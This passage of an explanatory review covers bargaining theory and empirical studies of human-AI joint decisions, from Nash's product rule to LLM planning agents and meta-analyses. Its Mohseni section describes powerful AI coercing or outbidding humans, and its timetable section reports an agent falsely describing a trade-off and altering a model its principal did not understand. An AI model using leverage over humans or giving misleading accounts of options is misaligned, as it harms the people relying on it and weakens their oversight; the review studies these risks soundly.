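B has both the highest sum and the highest product. Multiplying all the agent's utilities by ten, including its disagreement utility, doesn't change what the agent would choose. However, the sums become 30, 67 and 93, so adding utilities now favours C. The products become 80, 250 and 80, so the Nash solution is still B. The product rule therefore avoids the scaling problem that made equal weights misleading for the shared robot arm.

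Designers can add a human weight w by raising the human's gain to the power w and the agent's to the power 1 − w. B then wins for any w between about 0.23 and 0.77, whatever the units.

Nash derived the rule from four requirements, which Gupta, Karabag and colleagues set out in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025). The parties should not settle on an option if another would be better for both. Swapping their labels should make no difference, and neither should changing the units or zero point of either utility. Removing an option they didn't choose should not change their choice. Theorists dispute this last requirement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops it and gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. It also selects B here, where each party gets five of a possible eight.

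### How the disagreement point reflects power

A hypothetical example shows how much the disagreement point matters. A driver prefers a river road, but her navigation app favours the motorway. The river road is worth 100 to her and 60 to the app, the motorway 40 and 100, and the back streets 75 and 90.

| What happens if they don't agree | Disagreement point (driver, app) | Result |
|---|---|---|
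| She drives without the app | (100, 60) | River road |
| The car drives itself to suit the app | (40, 100) | Motorway |
| Nobody travels | (0, 0) | Back streets |

The preferences are the same in all three rows, and only the alternative to an agreement changes. In the first two rows, one party already gets its favourite route without an agreement, so it has nothing to gain from a compromise. In the last row, the back streets have the highest product, at 6,750. If the human decides alone when there is no agreement, her disagreement utility is her human-only baseline, and no bargain she accepts can leave her below it on her own scale.

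Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to humanity's future with advanced AI. In the model, the human population and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement payoff, which Mohseni distinguishes from what they had before AI existed. That payoff can be lower because, if talks failed, a powerful AI could harm humans or outbid them for land and energy.

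In the model, humans had a payoff of about 0.63 before AI. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so a quarter of the resources would restore that payoff. Suppose also that failing to agree would halve the payoff to 0.32, and that humans need 5% of the resources to keep doing the work the AI depends on, which would give them a payoff of only 0.18. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the human payoff approaches 0.32, the larger of the disagreement payoff and the payoff from that 5%. The agreement is peaceful and neither side would do better by refusing it, but humans end up with half their payoff from before AI.

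If the AI's objective gives no weight to humans, they can stay above their old payoff only with enough leverage. The share of resources they need must be smaller than the sum of two fractions:

- the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation
- the fraction of its potential output that humans could make it lose if bargaining failed.

If those fractions are 20% and 3%, humans who need 25% of the resources can't get that much. People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

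Once the AI no longer needs humans and they can't impose costs on it, they depend on the weight that its own objective gives to their payoff. Mohseni proves that this weight must be more than

κs / (κs + b)

where s is the share of resources humans need, b is their old payoff, and κ is the AI's output per unit of resources. If s stays at a quarter, the minimum is 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100. It approaches 1 only if the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to humans. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's, the required weight can stay well below 1.

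Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that more capable AI will need humans less and be less at risk from them. The model also describes whole populations, so it doesn't predict what happens between one driver and one app. A driver can usually turn the app off without retaliation. But her alternative to using it gets worse if she can no longer find her way without it, and the product rule then gives her a worse deal.

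### Bargaining without stated utilities

Changing the units doesn't affect which option the product rule selects, but the rule still requires numbers that show how much each party cares. People struggle to provide these numbers and may have reasons to misstate them.

Suppose a human and an agent must choose a point between 0 and 1. The human wants 0 and has a loss of x², while the agent wants 1 and has a loss of (x − 1)². If they fail to agree, each has a loss of 1. The Nash solution is 0.5. If the human's loss were x⁴, she would rank the points in the same order, but the solution would move to about 0.60, closer to the agent's favourite. If she reported a loss of x, it would move to 0.42, closer to her own. She can therefore gain an advantage by reporting different numbers for the same ranking.

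Gupta and colleagues propose a method that uses only directions. A mediator, which could be a program, starts with a proposal and repeats these steps.

1. It finds out which way each party would most like to move the proposal.
2. It multiplies each direction by the distance from the proposal to that party's favourite option.
3. It adds the results and moves the proposal a small step that way.

If the proposal is at 0.2, the human pulls left with a strength of 0.2 and the agent pulls right with a strength of 0.8. With a step size of 0.25, the proposal moves to 0.35, then to 0.425, and settles at 0.5. It would settle there whether the human's cost function was x, x² or x⁴. If the pulls were not scaled by distance, they would always be equal and the proposal would stay wherever the mediator started.

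The parties don't have to state their directions, because the mediator can estimate them by suggesting a different option and asking each party whether it is better than the current one. Each party answers "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

This method ignores how strong the parties' preferences are. With two parties and one quantity to choose, it always picks the midpoint between their favourites, even if one party has only a weak preference. It also replaces the problem of scaling utilities with one of scaling options, because the result depends on how the options are measured. Suppose a passenger wants to travel at 50 kilometres an hour and a self-driving car's objective favours 100, so the midpoint is 75. If the designers instead describe the options by how long 100 kilometres takes, the favourites are two hours and one hour, and the midpoint is an hour and a half, or about 67 kilometres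 an hour. A party can still gain by lying about its favourite. And because the formula contains no disagreement point, it doesn't guarantee that both parties do at least as well as they would without an agreement.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method based only on directions can find the Nash solution in every standard bargaining problem, so their method offers a different compromise rather than an approximation of Nash's. They also prove that their method converges when the costs are smooth and sufficiently curved. In a simulation, ten agents had to arrange themselves on a plane. When the researchers squared the size of the costs for half the agents, without changing how those agents ranked the outcomes, the Nash solution shifted heavily in their favour, while the direction-based solution stayed balanced.

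In a second simulation, ten investors with different views of risk shared a portfolio of up to 50 stocks. Each investor answered between 1 and 10,000 questions at every step. More questions gave more accurate results, and more stocks required more questions. Even with very few questions, the result was typically closer to the intended solution than the starting portfolio. But the investors were simulated with formulas, and no real person would answer thousands of questions for each small adjustment.

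### A trading game for people and language models

These solutions assume that someone can find out what the parties want and then apply the formula. In ordinary bargaining, the parties make offers and keep their valuations private. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and programs behave under these conditions.

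Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90, the first could swap a blue chip for the second's green chip and gain 30 cents, while the second would gain 40. Each player proposed three trades, which the others could accept or refuse. Players who made no trades kept their starting chips, so the disagreement point was a gain of zero.

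The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then ran the same games with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program designed for the game. That program tracked the other players' possible values and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most that a fully informed planner could achieve without making anyone worse off. The figures below are for the three-colour version.

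| Players | Share of the possible gain | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built program | Up to 80% | Self-interested, often refused |
| Language models | 62% | Generous to the other player, usually accepted |
| People | 59% | Closer to an even split, refused more often than the models' offers |

The language-model figure is for the better performers, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both GPT-4o and people. People and GPT-4o had similar totals but behaved differently, which would matter if they bargained with each other. A model that readily concedes might give a human most of the gains, or leave its owner with a poor deal.

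However, the experiment didn't test this, because people played only with people and each kind of program played only with the same kind. Both language models also date from May 2024, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. Qian and colleagues cite a study by Imas and colleagues that comes closer to delegated bargaining. People wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them, and outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly.

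### Weights that follow predictions

Nash's rule selects a single agreement, but a machine that serves two parties for a long time must also respond to what it learns, and the parties may have expected different things. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how such a machine should treat two *principals* (the people, companies or states it acts for) who differ in their beliefs as well as their aims.

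Critch looks for policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs. The theorem shows that a policy meets this standard only if, at every step, the machine maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂

for some pair of starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that the first principal's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁ is the first principal's expected utility according to those same beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second principal. The machine therefore gives more weight to the aims of whoever predicted its observations better.

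Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and they gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to what the machine then observes. Multiplying each weight by its principal's probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the same happens again, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for updating beliefs, but here the weights set how much each principal's wishes count in the machine's decisions.

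Critch explains the result with two people whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. The shifting weights produce this policy automatically. If the cake looks red, the first person's weight rises to 0.9, and the robot gives her the whole cake. No fixed pair of weights can give both people an expected 27.

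The policy amounts to a bet, and the two sides can't both be right about their chances. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each person gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from sharing it. The theorem guarantees efficiency as judged by the principals' own beliefs, even if those beliefs are badly wrong.

It also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only one principal counts as Pareto optimal, so the two principals still have to bargain over the weights, and their disagreement points matter again. Critch notes that the principals might exaggerate their alternatives or misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to an ordinary weighted sum of utilities.

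Applying this theorem to a human and an agent requires further assumptions. In Critch's model the machine has no interests of its own, but here the agent would be both the machine and one of its principals, and its objective would need the same standing as a person's. The human and the agent would also have to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If a driver notices that her app predicts traffic better than she does, she can adopt its forecasts. They then agree about the facts, and from then on the theorem gives no reason to move weight towards the app.

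If the driver doesn't adopt the agent's forecasts, even a small difference in accuracy shifts the weights substantially over time. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to each thing that happens, the agent gives 0.7, and the weights start out equal. Her weight falls to about 0.18 after ten observations and about 0.04 after 20. The agent's better forecasts are a good reason to trust it about traffic, but not to send her along roads she dislikes.

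Critch and Russell present the same theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) and note that they have not modelled principals who keep some active control over the machine after building it. A person using a joystick or steering wheel has that kind of control all the time.

### Switching control when choices diverge

Another approach leaves both sets of aims unchanged and decides who acts at each step. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* does this by comparing how often the human and the agent have chosen each action in the current situation. Unlike continuous blending, the method always executes one party's whole action, so w is 0 or 1 at each step.

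The comparison uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = S(average of the two) − ½ · S(human's) − ½ · S(agent's)

S is *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a set of choices is. D is 0 if the human and the agent choose each action with the same frequency as each other, and 1 if they never choose the same action. The agent acts if D is at or below a lower threshold, and the human acts if D is at or above an upper one. Between the thresholds, the human in the simulation acts with probability D, as a stand-in for a real person's decision about whether to step in. The examples below use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.85, from one of the paper's simulations.

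| Human goes left | Agent goes left | D | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 50% | 0.15 | Agent |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 | Human, with probability 0.53 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.92 | Human |

The first row counts as agreement, even though the agent will go right half the time and the human would do so only one time in ten. D also measures only how much the choices differ, not the stakes. A small divergence could matter a great deal if going right means driving off a cliff.

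Alternating control can make the pair's choices inconsistent even if each party is consistent. In the paper's example, the human values options A, B and C at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent values them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The pair chooses A over B and B over C when the human is in control, but C over A when the agent is in control. These choices form a cycle, so no single utility function can describe them. A fixed weighted sum can't produce a cycle because it gives each option one score.

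Such a cycle can cost the pair money. Suppose they have A, and a trader offers swaps for a small fee. The agent pays to exchange A for C, the human later pays to exchange C for B, and then she pays again to exchange B for A. They end up back at A with less money, although each approved only swaps they considered improvements.

The paper supports this rule with mathematical arguments and with simulations that have two situations, two actions and a simulated human. The human and agent policies usually still differed after 200 steps, but by 15,000 steps they matched in most of the settings tested. The paper concludes that the switching rule reliably brings the two into alignment.

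The simulation's learning rules make that result less impressive. After every step, the agent shifts its policy towards the action that the system executed. The simulated human does the same whenever the two are in the agreement zone, where the agent acts. A real person might go on wanting the same thing even if the agent keeps doing something else.

As the divergence approaches zero, the agent also takes every action, although the paper calls this arrangement "human arbitration". The simulated utility scores don't show whether this benefits the human, because a party's score for an action rises whenever the system executes that party's choice, whatever the consequences. The study has no human-only or agent-only baseline.

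### Does an agent's objective deserve any weight?

The Nash solution trades gains for the agent against gains for the human. An obvious objection is that the agent has no claim to any share of the gains. A navigation app doesn't suffer when a driver takes the river road. Some parts of an agent's objective are only engineering devices, such as the extra penalty that sped up the wildfire agent's training, and it would be strange for a person to give up part of what she wants to lower that penalty.

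Mohseni's use of bargaining theory doesn't conflict with this objection. The model treats an AI's preferences as a summary of its behaviour and predicts what that behaviour will lead to. Its predictions don't imply that the AI deserves what it gets or that its objective has any right to influence the decision.

The best reply is that an agent's objective often represents something that matters, such as the user's own safety, other people's interests, or the wishes of the system's owner. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it. This reply justifies giving the objective some weight, but how much depends on whose interests it represents.

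If the AI's objective represents the user's safety, both sides of the bargain represent her interests. The designers then need to find out how much risk she would accept, as was attempted with the building-search recommender, instead of dividing the gains between her and a machine. If the objective represents the owner's profit, the user is bargaining with a company. She may accept that in exchange for a free app, but she needs to know about the deal to judge it.

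Other people's interests have the strongest claim, but the Nash solution can give them too little weight. Suppose the app avoids the river road because it passes a school. If the driver can turn the app off, her disagreement point is taking the river road, and the bargain gives the children nothing because they can't stop her. A speed limit or a road closure would protect them better because it wouldn't depend on their bargaining power.

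The product rule gives the same result whatever units each party's utilities are in, which is also a weakness when the agent represents several people. If options A, B and C affect ten residents instead of one, multiplying the agent's utilities by ten still leaves B as the Nash solution. Treating each resident as a separate party, with the agent's original utilities, changes the result to C. The designers therefore have to decide how many people the agent represents before they can apply the formula.

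## Making a plan in conversation with a language-model agent

Bargaining methods require each party to state what it wants, at least as a direction. Someone planning a trip or a school timetable often can't do that. She might say only that mornings are hard for her family, then see a draft plan and realise she also cares about something else. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can interpret remarks like these, so a person and an agent can work out a plan by talking.

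### One parent and ten schools

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tests language-model agents on a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco, where the school district wanted to standardise start times. Each of ten schools must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables, far too many for a parent to compare.

The agent is a language model with access to a *solver*, a program that searches for the timetable that best meets a given objective. It starts with the district's objective, which has two parts. The first is the peak, the largest number of students who start at the same time, which roughly measures bus costs. The second is the average change from current start times.

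A second language model plays the decision-maker, who might be a parent, a principal, an administrator or a transport coordinator. Each decision-maker has a hidden utility function:

U = a · (start time at own school) + b · (peak within target) + c · (average change within target)

The start-time term is 1 for the person's favourite time, 0.5 for 8:40 and 0 for the opposite extreme. Each of the other terms is 1 if the timetable meets the person's target for it and 0 if it doesn't. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and measure how much each goal matters to the person.

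A conversation runs as follows.

1. The agent presents a timetable based on the district's objective.
2. The decision-maker enters the timetable into a utility calculator. In half of the conversations, the calculator reports only whether this is the best she can get. In the other half, it also reports which goals the timetable meets.
3. She responds in character, without revealing her utility function.
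4. The agent translates her response into changes to the objective or the constraints, runs the solver and presents the result.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until she has the best attainable timetable, gives up, or has taken 20 turns.

In the paper's full example, a parent at Ortega pre-kindergarten wants an early start (a = 0.252), a peak of at most 2,500 students (b = 0.332) and an average change of at most 11.5 minutes (c = 0.416). No timetable achieves all three, so the most she can get is 0.748 (b + c).

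| Timetable | Ortega starts | Average change | Peak | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 min | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| She asks for the earliest start | 7:50 | 19.5 min | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| She accepts 8:40 to reduce disruption | 8:40 | 11.5 min | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| She allows more change to lower the peak | 8:40 | 14.5 min | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| She asks for less change and a lower peak | 9:30 | 11.5 min | 2,453 | 0.748 |

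The parent began by asking for an earlier start and ended with Ortega starting ten minutes later than it does now. This is still the best result by her own utility function, because her other two goals together are worth more to her than an earlier start. The simulated parent's instructions contained her whole utility function from the start, so she discovered which of her goals were compatible, although Drossman and colleagues present such conversations as a way for people to discover their preferences.

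### Four agents compared

The researchers scored each conversation by dividing the utility of the best timetable found by the highest utility attainable. A conversation succeeded if the score was 1. They created 436 decision-makers, one for each combination of 109 utility functions, two styles of speaking (vague or precise) and the two kinds of calculator. Each decision-maker talked to four agents, all based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

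| Agent | Average score | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation (opening timetable) | 0.56 | 8.3% | – |
| Chatbot that writes its own code | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| The same with a briefing on the problem | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same with solver results in readable form | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| Briefing, readable results and four fixed tools instead of code | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

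The opening timetable is roughly an agent-only baseline, because it follows the district's objective without input from the decision-maker. The study has no human-only baseline.

Most of the benefit came from exchanging multiple messages. When the best agent could reply only once, it succeeded in 16.7% of cases, or 26.3% if the decision-maker was told to share everything in her first message. The agent's design mattered less with GPT-5, a newer model, with which the plain chatbot succeeded in 44.7% of conversations and the agent with fixed tools in 63.3%.

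How well the decision-makers could explain themselves also affected the result. The best agent succeeded with 76.1% of the precise decision-makers who had the detailed calculator, but with only 44.0% of the vague ones who knew only whether they had reached the best result. The second group may be more like an ordinary parent. The scoring is also lenient, because it credits the best timetable that came up in the conversation even if the decision-maker settled for a worse one.

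### Influence without a weight

These conversations have no equivalent of w, so the balance depends on which plans the agent proposes, what it asks, how it describes the trade-offs and who approves the plan.

The agent's tools affect what it proposes. The best agent can fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weights on the district's two objectives, limit either objective, or undo an earlier change. It cannot record that a parent would prefer an earlier start but doesn't require one. So when the Ortega parent asked for 7:50, the agent treated her wish as a fixed requirement, and the average change more than doubled. It kept Ortega at 7:50 or 8:40 until her seventh message, so she would not have seen the timetable that suited her best if she had given up sooner.

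The agent's opening questions had encouraged this, because they were all about how early Ortega should start. An agent that asks too little also favours people who volunteer information. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, tested a car assistant with pairs of simulated users who differed only in whether they mentioned their travel preferences unprompted. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant was 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to satisfy the preferences of users who volunteered them.

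Some preferences are hard to elicit even for an agent that asks. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested agents on 200 shopping and travel-planning tasks with simulated users. The agents had the most trouble with preferences that only emerge when something triggers them and with preferences that can't be met. The Ortega parent had both kinds. Instructing the agents to reason about their uncertainty didn't improve the results.

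An agent can also control which decisions reach the person. The travel planner in *Human Tool* (2026) determines when a question needs the user's decision. It then calls on the user as it would call on a piece of software, for example to choose between cost and comfort or between several valid itineraries.

An agent can describe a trade-off misleadingly even when it has no reason to deceive. After the Ortega parent accepted 8:40, she asked for a lower peak. The agent replied that allowing an average change of up to 20 minutes would not reduce the peak. The paper's own data on the schools contradict this. Moving Galileo High School to 8:40, and Balboa High School and James Lick Middle School to 7:50, lowers the peak to 2,406 students with an average change of 17.5 minutes. The solver was probably minimising a mix of the district's two objectives, and the agent mistook the resulting peak for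 the lowest possible one.

The mistake did not harm this parent, because that timetable would have given her a utility of only 0.458. But a parent who cared mainly about an 8:40 start and a low peak would have given up an attainable plan because of a false statement she couldn't check.

The parent's right to approve the plan offers limited protection against such errors. In another conversation, an agent that wrote its own code suggested leaving some schools without a start time, to show how tight the constraints were. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent changed the model so that one school no longer needed a start time. The principal formally made the final decision but didn't understand what the change meant. The agent with fixed tools could not have made this change.

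The test also scores a timetable that affects ten schools by one parent's utility alone, so everyone else, including other families, counts only as far as she cares about disruption and crowding. In practice many people would have a say, and Drossman and colleagues suggest extending the method to several stakeholders.

### Showing consequences before the choice

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents show people the likely consequences of several plans before asking for approval. It contains no test results.

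In their example, an agent planning a trip across several cities prefers a cheap flight connection with a one-hour layover. Today's agents would typically present that option and ask for approval, and the traveller might accept without noticing the risk of delay. Under the proposal, the agent would also show her the possible consequences of each option. The short layover carries a 30% risk of delay, a later flight avoids that risk for $50 more, and a flight to a different airport would give her possibilities she hadn't considered.

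These figures let her apply her own preferences. The later flight is worth the money if a delay would cost her more than about $167, since 30% of $167 is $50. But the agent supplies the figures, and if it put the risk at 10%, the threshold would rise to $500 and many travellers would choose the short layover. He and Lim acknowledge that language models may invent details or predict overly optimistic outcomes. The agent also chooses which futures to show, so it has much the same power as a shortlisting tool.

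### An agent that speaks for a person

People who find such conversations tedious might prefer an agent to answer for them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to design agents that would represent their views on home energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the participant's comments went into the description and the agent tried again. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions about new situations.

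Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. They hadn't seen its answers to the new questions, which matched their own only some of the time. Unlike the people, the agents never chose a neutral answer. They also took strong positions more often and resembled one another more than the people did. The agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which an agent can get right without knowing anything about the individual.

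Some of the errors were consistently in one direction. When an agent and its owner took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging at times of low renewable power, the agent was always in favour and the owner against. The participants worried about needing the car urgently, whereas the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents had no specific information on the subject. If such agents answered for thousands of households, errors like these would add up instead of cancelling out, and no single user would notice.

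Participants also shifted their views towards their agents' answers. One man who opposed automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and decided that he objected only to control by outsiders, which may have been a useful clarification. Another participant thought that a discounted tariff for poorer households should require them to use power at certain times. The agent pointed out that this would be hard for some families, and the participant then said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Such agreement doesn't show that the agent represented the person's original view.

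Fell argues that taking part in the design can create overtrust. Participants saw only a few tests, most of which ended well because they could fix the agent. They may also have been fond of something they had helped to make, or have mistaken general statements for personal ones. But the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't helped to make their agents, so it can't show that participation caused the overtrust. People's opinions on unfamiliar topics also vary from day to day, which would produce some mismatches even with a perfect agent.

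Participants said they would want an agent to advise them at first and act only with their permission. But they liked the idea of an agent partly because they found energy tariffs a chore. Fell therefore expects some of them to approve bad recommendations without noticing.

### Tests with real people

Early language models were poor planning partners. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 13 people held 77 conversations with GPT-3. They reached worse decisions than pairs of humans, despite having longer conversations. The model often repeated similar proposals, and the researchers told participants to accept the best one they could get when this happened.

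Later models did much better. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) had 99 people work with an agent based on GPT-4o in 150 sessions. The person and the agent could both edit a shared document and send messages at any time. Participants then compared the joint result with what an agent produced alone from the initial request.

| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1 to 5) |
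|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Analysing data | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Writing a review of related research | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

These results favour collaboration over the agent alone, but the judges had helped to make the collaborative output and may have preferred it for that reason. The main experiment had no condition in which people worked without the agent. Satisfaction was lowest for the research review, where users had expert knowledge and firm views about how to organise the material, and often had to direct the agent step by step. Communication failed at some point in 65% of sessions, for instance when the agent worked without telling the user what it was doing.

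Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with GPT-4o playing the user. In travel planning, the agent and simulated user together finished 73.5% of plans within the 30-step limit, compared with 87.3% for the agent alone. The pairs' finished plans were better, with an average quality of 0.667 against 0.591. But if an unfinished plan counts as zero, the pairs averaged 0.49 and the agent alone 0.52. Real participants finished every plan, which the researchers attributed to the participants' determination to finish.

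### How far to trust simulated people

Simulated people make large tests affordable. The 3,488 conversations about school timetables cost $800, about 23 cents each, and other researchers can repeat them with a new agent. Researchers also know the simulated decision-makers' preferences in advance. The Ortega parent's utility function couldn't change during the conversation, so her final agreement wasn't the result of persuasion, which researchers can't rule out for Fell's participants.

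For the same reason, the school test can't detect an agent that changes what people want. The simulated decision-makers also had instructions not to accept less than the maximum, even if the agent called a plan "balanced" or "ideal". Real parents have no such instructions, and no calculator that shows when a better timetable exists.

Without such instructions, simulated people tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the real people, gave more information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real people, the best simulator scored 76, while groups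 of real people scored about 93 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

Tests with simulated customers can overestimate or underestimate an agent's success, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that these tests overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

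Comparisons between agents are probably more reliable than the success rates themselves, because every agent faces the same simulated people. But rankings can also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. When Zhu and colleagues compared two revisions of a business contract, simulated clients with detailed personal descriptions accepted one revision 17 percentage points more often than the other. Simulated clients without these descriptions accepted it 16 points less often, although other differences in the instructions may have contributed to the reversal. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test on real people.

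## Does the joint decision beat the human alone and the agent alone?

Few of the studies described so far tested both the human alone and the agent alone, and those that did each covered only a handful of tasks. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for a general pattern by combining experiments that had measured the human, the AI and the pair on the same task. They found 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 comparisons between them. The experiments measured performance, using scores such as accuracy, error and quality, so we can learn much less from them about conflicting preferences than about how well people and AI pool their abilities.

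### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

To put different scores on one scale, the synthesis uses *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementarity, which means doing better than both. The second result varied with the type of task and with whether the human or the AI was better at it.

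| Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned some parts of the task to the human and others to the AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either party alone (g = 0.22), but not significantly.

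That evidence runs to mid-2023 and comes mostly from systems that predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis of October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares almost no studies with their earlier one. In it, pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI alone, and falls in size to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The intervals of the two syntheses overlap and the tasks differ, so the figures don't show that teamwork has got worse.

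Human-AI pairs in the newer studies did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone, unlike in 2024. Both findings are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so controlled experiments would have to confirm them.

AI agents did most of the work on *AutoAnalysis*, including searching for papers, selecting them and extracting the numbers. An auditing agent built on a different family of models checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were just as small. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when unsuccessful small studies go unpublished.

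### How a pair loses to its better member

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 synthesis, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People sometimes follow AI advice without checking it and sometimes ignore it when it is right.

In the fake-review experiment, the AI judged 73% of hotel reviews correctly and people judged 55% correctly. If their errors were independent, then in 100 reviews about 33 would be judged correctly only by the AI and 15 only by the person. A person who overrode the AI in half of these disagreements would lose about 16 correct answers and gain 7, so the pair would score 64%. To beat the AI, the person's rate of overriding it would have to be more than 2.2 times as high when it is wrong as when it is right. The actual pairs scored 69%, which is below the AI's score alone.

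Replacing the human's judgement with a formula doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which both parties give *calibrated* probabilities, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases a party rates at 90%. They prove that any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

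The following 100 invented cases show how this can happen.

| Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases | Cases where the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 12 |

Both parties are calibrated, and each gets 78 cases right alone. A rule that follows the more confident party answers yes in the first three rows and gets only 76 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers. A system with records of past disagreements could learn that the answer in the middle rows is usually no, and would then get 80 right. Peng and colleagues describe one arrangement that has guarantees, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

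### Agreeing with the person when she is confident

An accurate adviser can also lose influence by contradicting people when they feel sure. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build this into a model of the human. She keeps her own answer whenever her confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise she follows the AI with probability

r = 1 − (share of her confident cases on which the AI disagrees with her)

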